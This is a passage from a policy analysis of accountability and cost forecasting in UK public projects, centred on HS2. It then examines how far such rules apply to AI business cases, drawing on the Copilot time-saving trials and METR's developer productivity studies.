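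These averages may understate a full term. If they count the time served so far by people still in post, the typical owner would be about halfway through, so 2.1 years would imply terms of roughly four years. Even four years is short for a large project. HS2, a high-speed railway between London and Birmingham, got its final go-ahead in 2020, and the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) puts the first trains between May 2036 and October 2039. With four-year terms, about four owners would serve between approval and the earliest opening date, and checking the passenger forecasts would take longer still.

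In February 2024, after the government had cancelled HS2's northern sections, a new letter confirmed Alan Over as owner of what remained (Kelly and Smallwood, 2024, *HS2 Programme SRO appointment letter*). By September 2025 the Department for Transport was recruiting the next official to take senior responsibility for the railway (Dunton, *DfT offers £173k a year for next major rail projects DG*). Scott's contract expires in August 2027, nine months before his programme is due to close, although he is expected under his letter to stay to the end.

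Some letters are also issued after the person has started the job. Scott took over on 20 April 2026, but his letter makes him personally accountable to select committees only from 28 July, the date of the letter. The senior responsible owner of a rail upgrade across the Pennines started in May 2025, and *Transpennine Route Upgrade programme SRO appointment letter* (Shanmugalingam and Wood, 2026) confirmed the appointment in March 2026.

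Owners may also have too much to do. Brennan (2015), in *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner (SRO)*, put one person in charge of three court and criminal justice programmes and made her accountable for their agreed benefits. James Stewart, a former head of the government body Infrastructure UK, reviewed HS2 at the transport secretary's request. Stewart (2025), in *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, found that HS2's owner was also handling Euston station, a possible line from Birmingham to Manchester and another large rail programme in the north, a workload he called unrealistic.

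The Prime Minister commissioned a follow-up, *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), which recommends that nobody own two distinct programmes at once. But full-time owners can still lack power. In 2013 the National Audit Office quoted a parliamentary committee's finding that owners oversaw projects without the authority or information to manage them.

### How the arrangement worked on HS2

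The follow-up review lists the published estimates for the London to Birmingham section. The figures are in 2019 prices and include the full contingency.

| Year of estimate | Cost (£ billion) | Increase on previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 20.5 | – |
| 2013 | 26.8 | 31% |
| 2020 | 44.6 | 66% |
| 2023 | 54 | 21% |
| 2024 | 66 | 22% |
| 2026 | 82.2 | 25% |

The 2026 figure, which is the top of a range, is 84 percent higher than the 2020 figure. The National Audit Office attributes the increase to inefficient construction and changes of scope as well as underestimation, so not all of it is forecast error.

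The 2020 budget already included a correction for optimism. Stewart reports that the Department for Transport started from an estimate of £35 billion and used reference class forecasting to add £5 billion for a P50 target and another £5 billion for a P75 limit. He considers both levels too low and suggests P70 and P95 instead.

Officials told ministers that the budget would cover the cost growth seen in 70 to 75 percent of comparable projects. The follow-up reviewer thought the information was too poor for a reliable comparison, and that making one risked giving ministers a false sense of security. The officials had also warned that costs might rise further, but ministers got little idea of by how much.

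The reviewer recommends telling ministers whether officials have low, medium or high confidence in an estimate, as intelligence agencies do. These labels are easier to understand than P-values such as P75, but harder to check later because they don't specify how often estimates should prove correct. About a quarter of projects should exceed a P75 estimate, so an auditor with enough results can test whether a department's P75 estimates are set at the right level.

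The accounting officer's assessments did not stop the project either, though there were four in 2019 alone. The officer acknowledged that the first phase no longer fitted its budget, but concluded that spending could continue without a ministerial direction because the government was reviewing the project and would have to set a new budget if it went ahead. The officer judged the project's value on the assumption that both phases would be built, since the first would be poor value alone, but the government cancelled the second in 2023.

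The reviewer considered these decisions reasonable at the time, given that government policy was to build the whole line, but thought officials should have made it much clearer that the second phase's design was less mature. The Department for Transport has since calculated that, at today's estimated costs, the benefits in 2020 would have been only 0.3 to 0.4 times the costs. Giving officials the right to demand a direction does little good if the figures that should prompt them to use it are too favourable.

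### Why bad news travelled slowly

Stewart describes a desire to show an "affordable cost" at each major approval. Prices in the main construction contracts came down to what seemed affordable, while the government kept the risks they excluded. The allowance for those risks also proved too low. In 2019, a board member of HS2 Ltd, the company building the railway, complained that the data supplied to the board formed "a veil" over less good news. Two years later, another review found the board's papers still unwieldy.

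HS2 Ltd and the Department for Transport also disagreed about the cost. In late 2023, the company expected £49–57 billion and the Department £45–54 billion, both in 2019 prices. The estimates differed partly because the company's predated the cancellation of the second phase. By June 2024, the company had raised its range to £54–66 billion, which the Department called unreliable. The range was unreliable, but the latest upper estimate suggests that it was too low.

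The dispute arose partly because officials feared the company would spend any larger budget without trying to control costs. They used the same number as a forecast and as a spending limit, so accepting a realistic forecast meant raising the limit. Stewart found that the low limit imposed little discipline anyway. Once people saw they could not meet it, they began to ignore the performance measures tied to it.

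Several people also shared responsibility. The Department's top civil servant and HS2 Ltd's chief executive were both accounting officers, one director general was the owner, and for a time another represented the government as shareholder. Stewart said this structure blurred accountability. The follow-up reviewer defended having two accounting officers, because Parliament could then question the chief executive directly, but welcomed the decision to put one director general in charge of both the owner and shareholder roles.

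Both reviewers considered HS2 Ltd's leadership and staffing central to the failure. The company got a new chief executive in December 2024 and later a new chair. In a House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025), one speaker asked whether the Department had made equally significant changes among its own senior staff. The follow-up reviewer found no reason to doubt the officials' integrity, but said sanctions on HS2 Ltd for underperformance and poor information had been inadequate or poorly applied.

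### What accountability does to judgment

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies accountability and forecasting, told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects decisions but does not always improve them. Sometimes it leads people to adopt the views of whoever will judge them.

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this question. They found that accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned about it before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how people had reached their judgment. People who had already committed themselves tended to defend their position instead. The review was narrative, so it does not give an average effect size.

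A business case rarely meets these conditions. The sponsor usually knows that the minister wants an affordable project, and an owner who takes over later inherits a forecast that the department has already defended in public. Questions from a select committee years later make forecasters think harder about the original estimate only if they expected those questions at the time.

Researchers distinguish outcome accountability, being judged on whether a forecast came true, from process accountability, being judged on how the forecaster made it. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in a 1996 experiment on probability judgments. Participants who expected to justify their method gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that events they called 70 percent likely happened closer to 70 percent of the time. Participants who expected to be judged on their results did not show this benefit.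 *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites this experiment among the evidence that accountability can help.

An experimental session gives people little chance to learn from their mistakes, so it may be a poor test of outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) instead used a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand participants to one of four conditions: no accountability, accountability for process, accountability for outcomes, or a mixture of both.

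Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those judged on outcomes were more accurate than those judged on process, and the gap grew over time, as would be expected if they were learning from results. But forecasters judged on process were better at sharing what they knew, and people who read their explanations became more accurate. Combining the two kinds of accountability produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better explanations than outcome accountability alone.

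Forecasters in the tournament gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. They revised them as news arrived and received scores on many questions within months. They could not influence the events and gained nothing by making one answer look more likely. A project sponsor, by contrast, may make one forecast in ten years, can affect the result, and wins approval by making the project look good.

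The experiment therefore supports outcome accountability for forecasts that can soon be checked, such as next quarter's spending or the date of a design milestone, but it is much weaker evidence about the original business case. Large public projects are often both highly random and politically charged, and *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks with either trait and sometimes made it worse.

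Approvers can apply process accountability on the day of the decision, without waiting ten years for the outcome. They can ask which past projects the forecaster used for comparison, who chose the main assumptions and whether any earlier estimate was less favourable. But sponsors can learn to give acceptable answers without forecasting better. Edinburgh's tram company had outside reviewers endorse its methods, but its budget was still far too low.

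### How the fear of blame distorts forecasts

An owner who expects blame for overruns has a reason to pad the budget. Suppose costs vary around an honest forecast of £100 million with a standard deviation of £20 million, and each million over budget brings nine times as much blame as each million under. The owner minimises average blame by forecasting about £126 million, the P90, which costs have a 90% chance of not exceeding. Overruns fall from half of all projects to a tenth, but the typical error (root-mean-square) rises from £20 million to about £33 million. Fear of blame may also partly explain the Norwegian road authority's overestimates.

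Blame can also stop officials from taking risks that the government should accept. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of gaining £100 million and a 40 percent chance of losing £50 million, so it is worth £40 million on average. If an official gets one unit of credit for a success and three units of blame for a failure, approving the project will leave the official 0.6 units worse off on average. Yet a government that approved ten such projects would gain £400 million on average, and if their results were independent, it would lose money overall only about 5 percent of the time.

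IRPP's *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse* (2026), a Canadian policy memo, argues that repeated failures of large government computer systems have made officials risk-averse and have spread responsibility among them. It recommends spending caps and smaller projects. Smaller projects would limit the damage from each failure and produce results sooner, making it easier to learn from forecasts.

Short terms in post give officials a reason to conceal problems. Suppose an owner would lose 10 units of reputation by admitting a problem today, and 20 if caught hiding it. The problem will surface in three years, and the owner has a 40 percent chance of leaving in each of them. The owner has only a 22 percent chance of still being in post when it surfaces, so the average loss from hiding it is 4.3 units. To make admission the better choice, the department would have to raise the penalty for concealment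 above about 46 units, penalise owners after they leave, or reduce the loss from admitting the problem to below 4.3 units.

The National Audit Office has described several cases in which bad news did not reach the people who needed it. FiReControl was a plan to replace local fire control rooms in England with nine regional centres. In 2009 a government review warned of a possible "cultural failing" to share bad news early. The government cancelled the project the following year, after wasting at least £482 million. In a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line, legal advisers raised concerns about how the Department for Transport was treating bidders, but nobody passed their advice to ministers or the department's top official. Fear of blame would give officials a motive to withhold bad news, but these cases do not show that it was the cause.

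People who are responsible for a decision may also keep spending to justify it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide money between two parts of a company. Students whose earlier choice had gone badly put more money into the failing part than students who had inherited the choice from someone else. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people judged on how they made a decision were less likely to do this than people judged on its outcome. Putting someone new in charge can therefore help a department stop a bad project, but it also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the forecast.

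But continuing an expensive project is sometimes the right decision. In May 2026, the Department for Transport estimated that the benefits of finishing HS2 would be between 1.5 and 6.4 times the remaining costs. Following Treasury guidance, it ignored the money already spent and counted the cancellation costs that finishing the line would avoid. The first forecast is especially important because stopping may no longer make sense by the time a better one is available.

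### Learning and consequences

Robert Watt, a senior Irish official, argued against blame at a summer school in July 2026. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gotcha’ blame culture must end if key projects to be delivered faster* (2026), he called for a "culture of learning" and wanted politicians and officials to be able to take "balanced risks" and to have support when schemes went wrong. The calculations above partly support his view, since harsher blame can make officials pad budgets, reject good projects and conceal problems.

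Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that critics blame intelligence analysts both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They call this "accountability ping-pong" and say it encourages symbolic reforms. They propose starting instead with agreed measures of accuracy that rival political camps can trust. Project approvers can do the same as these critics if they demand larger reserves after an overrun and then complain about idle money when projects finish under budget.

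The usual reply to Watt is that nothing changes without consequences. Stewart found that the recommendations of earlier reviews of HS2 had too little effect. By February 2026, the Department for Transport and HS2 Ltd had implemented only 45 of the 124 recommendations they accepted from several reviews, although they expected to complete all but one by spring 2027. The follow-up reviewer wanted ministers to be more willing to replace the leaders of public companies, and argued that avoiding difficult personnel decisions does more harm than making them.

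These positions are compatible if the consequences depend on what an official did, not on how the project turned out. An official who told ministers that a project had a 30 percent chance of exceeding its budget should not be punished merely because it did, but one who withheld a higher estimate should face consequences even if the project finishes on budget. To apply this rule, the department needs to keep the original forecast, its stated uncertainty and any competing estimates. It also has to protect people who report bad news early, as Stewart recommends in a proposed charter between HS2 Ltd and the Department.

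### How many results does it take to judge a forecaster?

A single bad result is weak evidence of bias. Suppose an honest forecaster's errors average zero, a biased forecaster's projects overrun by 28 percent on average, and both have a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, as in the transport data that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected. The biased forecaster is then only about 1.9 times as likely as the honest one to have a project overrun by 50 percent. An approver who had thought the forecaster equally likely to be honest or biased would, after seeing that overrun, put the chance of bias at 66 percent. An honest forecaster would see an overrun at least this large on about one project in ten.

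More results help because honest errors tend to cancel out. With a bias of b and a spread of s, the number of independent results needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (s/b)²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias and a 5 percent risk of accusing an unbiased forecaster. The figures in the table apply only if the approver already knows the normal spread of errors.

| Forecaster's bias (percentage points) | Results needed with a spread of 39 | Results needed with a spread of 20 |
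|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 32 |
| 20 | 30 | 8 |
| 30 | 14 | 4 |

Approvers can learn more by judging a department or a forecasting method than by judging one owner, because the results accumulate faster. An official who completes a large project every four years would need 120 years to produce 30 results, while a department that completes ten a year would need three years.

Even 30 results may be too few if the same events affect many projects. Construction prices in Britain rose by 31 percent between early 2019 and late 2024, which would have pushed costs above forecast on most projects under way at the time, unless the forecasts were adjusted for inflation. If the forecast errors of any two projects have a correlation of 0.2, 30 projects provide only as much information about the average error as 4.4 independent ones. Adding more projects from the same period cannot raise the equivalent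 number of independent projects above five.

Choosing projects for their favourable forecasts also favours those with overoptimistic ones, so approved projects tend to fall short of their forecasts even when the forecasters are honest. Reviewers who test for bias by assuming that the average error should be zero will eventually conclude that honest forecasters are biased.

A fairer test compares forecasters whose projects passed the same kind of approval during the same years. This removes much of the effect of shared events and selection, and can show whether one forecaster is unusually optimistic. But if every forecaster exaggerates by 30 percent, the comparison will not show it.

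## Can these rules be applied to business cases for AI?

Forecasts for AI projects should be easier to check than forecasts for railways, because an office can find out within months whether an AI assistant helps, while a railway forecaster may wait ten years or more for a single result. So far, however, the British government's best-known estimate of the benefits, 26 minutes saved per person per day, is based on how much time users thought they had saved. An experiment with software developers found that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

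### What is different about an AI project

An approver has few finished AI projects to compare with a new one, and the tools may change before staff start using them. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours to make a piece of software run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot does not show how much time either model saves compared with no AI. But a business case based on tests of the older model would have been too pessimistic for this kind of work, an error that is rare in railway forecasts.

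Costs are also hard to estimate. A forecast that covers only the software's purchase price leaves out monthly computing charges, the work of connecting the software to other systems, and the time staff spend correcting its output.

The main benefit of an AI project is usually saved staff time, which does not appear in any account the way fares or tolls do. The supplier knows the product best and may provide the forecast, but it earns money if the approver believes that forecast.

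### From 26 minutes to a sum of money

The 26-minute figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Between October and December 2024, twelve government organisations gave 20,000 staff a licence for Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range for their average daily time saving in a survey, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

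Suppose a department wants to use this in a business case for 20,000 licences. Its staff work 225 days a year, 7.5 hours a day, and an hour of their time costs £30. Each licence costs £400 a year, including training. The reported saving would then be worth £2,925 per person a year.

| Step | Assumption | Annual value (£ million) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the reported saving for every licence | 26 minutes a day | 58.5 | A survey that non-users also answer |
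| Leave out people who do not use the tool | 80% use it | 46.8 | Usage records |
| Replace reported time with real time | Half the saving is real | 23.4 | Timed work with and without the tool |
| Count only time that staff put to good use | Half goes into useful work | 11.7 | Results, such as cases closed |
| Subtract the cost | £8 million | 3.7 | Invoices and records of training time |

The trial provides evidence for the first two steps, since about 80 percent of licence holders were active. The two figures of one half in the next steps are invented for the example, and the decision depends on them. If only a quarter of the reported saving is real, the department loses about £2 million a year.

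The £11.7 million is not a cash saving either. The department could cut its budget by that amount only if it employed about 230 fewer people. Otherwise the benefit is extra or better work, and the business case should state what that work is and how to recognise it.

The Government Digital Service warned that users had reported the savings themselves, and that it could not tell how they had spent the time saved. Others who used the figure gave these cautions less weight. In UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), the minister called the method "robust" and linked the trial to better value for the taxpayer. Microsoft described a significant productivity boost "when scaled across the public workforce", and promised in an event invitation, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, to explain how departments had "achieved" the 26 minutes.

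*UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reports that the government wants £45 billion a year in public-sector productivity savings, with AI central to the plan. If each Copilot user saved £2,925 a year, meeting that target would take about 15 million users, more than twice the number of people the public sector employs. Even if the saving per user is taken at face value, office assistants could supply only part of the target.

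### A second look at the same tool

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, also ran its own evaluation, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave about 70 percent of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked the licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Three hundred people returned usable diaries.

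The evaluators then made two deductions. If nobody used Copilot's output, they counted the time spent on it as a loss. They did the same if the person had taken on the task only because Copilot was available. Across nearly all the recorded tasks, the average saving fell from about 63 minutes to 53 after the first deduction and 27 after the second. For data analysis, the saving fell from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and for making images, a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of 0.5 hours.

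The second deduction is severe, because a new task can be worth doing. For example, a written record may be useful for a meeting that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, but the method counts it only as a cost.

The final figure is about 24 minutes per respondent per working day, close to the cross-government average. Without the deductions it would be nearly an hour. The cross-government average is hard to use in a business case because nobody knows whether users in that larger survey had already subtracted wasted and additional work. If they had not, and their work was similar, their net saving would be less than half of what they reported. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day in its own trial, described by Markson (2026) in *Copilot trial*.

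Usage records are another way to check the figure of 26 minutes saved a day. Licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade made an average of 1.14 requests to Copilot per working day, so each request would have had to save about 23 minutes. A request could plausibly save that much time on a long report, but not on an email.

The evaluators also timed six people with Copilot and five without it on short tasks. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the accuracy of the results from 1 to 5.

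| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. Still, the test contradicts the diaries on data analysis, where users believed they had saved time. Time alone is also a poor measure, since the slides took less time to make but were much worse.

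Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it, and the department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so the result does not show that productivity stayed the same. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The department was still assessing value for money when it published the evaluation.

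### When developers forecast their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of forecast and result. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large, established software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

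| | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers had no funding to win by exaggerating, so their optimism looks sincere. Doing the work barely changed their minds, which is more troubling for auditors. An auditor who relied on their recollections would have reported a saving of 20 percent against a forecast of 24 percent and concluded that the project was nearly on target.

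The slowdown finding is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten developers from the first study finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished 4 percent faster, although both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50 percent held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The study therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

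Time saved can also overstate value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build, in an hour, an interactive chart that would once have taken a week, but nobody would have spent a week on it. METR doubts even the lower figures, and its own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven employees on the tasks they gave to AI, and treats these figures as an upper limit on the real gain.

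Even if AI makes each worker more productive, the organisation may not benefit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but overall output rose by less, partly because colleagues took longer to review code that AI agents helped write and asked for changes more often. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes similar data on 22,000 developers, in which review times and bugs grew several times faster than individual output.

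Suppose a team spends 40 percent of its time writing code and 20 percent reviewing it. If AI halves the writing time but reviews take 50 percent longer, the team saves 10 percent of its time. The forecast saving would have been 20 percent if the business case had counted only the time spent writing code.

### How many organisations check?

Two surveys from late 2026 suggest that many companies do not know what they have gained from AI. Version 1, a technology consultancy, polled 2,001 business leaders in Britain and Ireland. Eighty percent considered their organisations ready to measure the returns on AI, but only 16 percent consistently tracked and reported them (Business Quarter, *AI investment outpaces measurement of returns*, 2026). Komprise, which sells data management software, polled 500 technical decision-makers. Sixty-eight percent called their organisations maturing or mature in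 AI, and 28 percent had measured returns (Sugue, *Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI*, 2026).

Both companies have an interest in the result. Version 1 advises clients on getting value from technology, and Komprise sells products meant to fix the badly organised data that it blames in its survey. The 16 and 28 percent figures are also not comparable, because a company that measured its returns only once would count in the second survey but not in the first.

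Governments can at least apply the rules they already have for other projects. In Britain, the Green Book's corrections for optimism and the publication rules for major projects also apply to AI systems. Norway's outside reviews cover state digital projects above a set cost.

An AI purchase can be too small for these rules to apply. If a ministry buys an AI assistant for a few thousand staff, the purchase can be well below the Norwegian threshold and far too small for the British list of major projects. The ministry can then renew the licences every year. Even major British projects often lack good evaluation plans.

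### Which rules carry over

Recording a baseline matters more for an AI project than for a road project. An auditor can look up a road's original cost estimate years later, but once staff refuse to work without AI, nobody can easily measure how long their work used to take. The sponsor therefore has to record how long the work takes, and its quality, before the rollout. The record should also include the model and price used in the forecast, so that an auditor can tell whether the results differed because the forecast was bad or because the product changed.

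Staged funding suits AI because a department can buy licences in batches. It could give the first batch to randomly chosen staff and compare their results with those of people still waiting. A saving of 26 minutes a day is about 6 percent of working time. If the standard deviation in cases closed per person is 30 percent of the average, a trial with about 390 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6 percent gain. Detecting half that gain would take about 1,570 people in each group, and more if whole teams receive the tool together. The cross-government trial had 20,000 licences, many times more than it would have needed for this comparison.

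Quick results also make it more reasonable to judge forecasters on outcomes. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, this worked for people who made many forecasts and soon learned the answers. A manager who introduces AI in ten teams over a year is in a similar position, provided that somebody else measures the results. The supplier's dashboard can show how often staff use a tool, but not what the department gained from it.

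Uplifts drawn from past projects are much less useful for correcting forecasts of benefits. In METR's first experiment, the developers expected to need 76 percent of their usual time but needed 119 percent, so an approver would have learned to add 57 percent to such forecasts. In the second experiment, the returning developers took 82 percent of their usual time, so if they had forecast 76 percent again, the right correction would have been only about 8 percent. These samples are small, but they show how quickly a correction can go out of date.

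Reference class forecasting can still help with the costs of connecting an AI system to old databases and training staff, because this work resembles earlier computing projects. The approver could apply an existing IT uplift to those costs and rely on a staged trial to assess the benefits.

### Could AI check the business case?

An approver could use an AI model to look for missing costs, compare a proposal with older ones and check its assumptions. This would be much cheaper than the Norwegian reviews and could cover the small projects that nobody reviews now. The evidence on similar tasks is mixed. In the timed test above, Copilot helped people summarise reports but made their spreadsheet analysis worse, and reviewing business cases requires both skills. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* still found that none of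 six models could do the research group Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of its employees.

Testing a model on old business cases would be misleading, because its training data may include the results of projects such as the Channel Tunnel or the Edinburgh tram. A fair test would use projects whose results appeared only after the model's training ended, and would compare the model's forecasts with those of the sponsor and a human reviewer.

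If sponsors can use the same model as the approver, they can revise a proposal until the model flags no problems, without improving the forecast. An approver would do better to have the model produce its own estimate from the records of finished projects before giving it the sponsor's figure.
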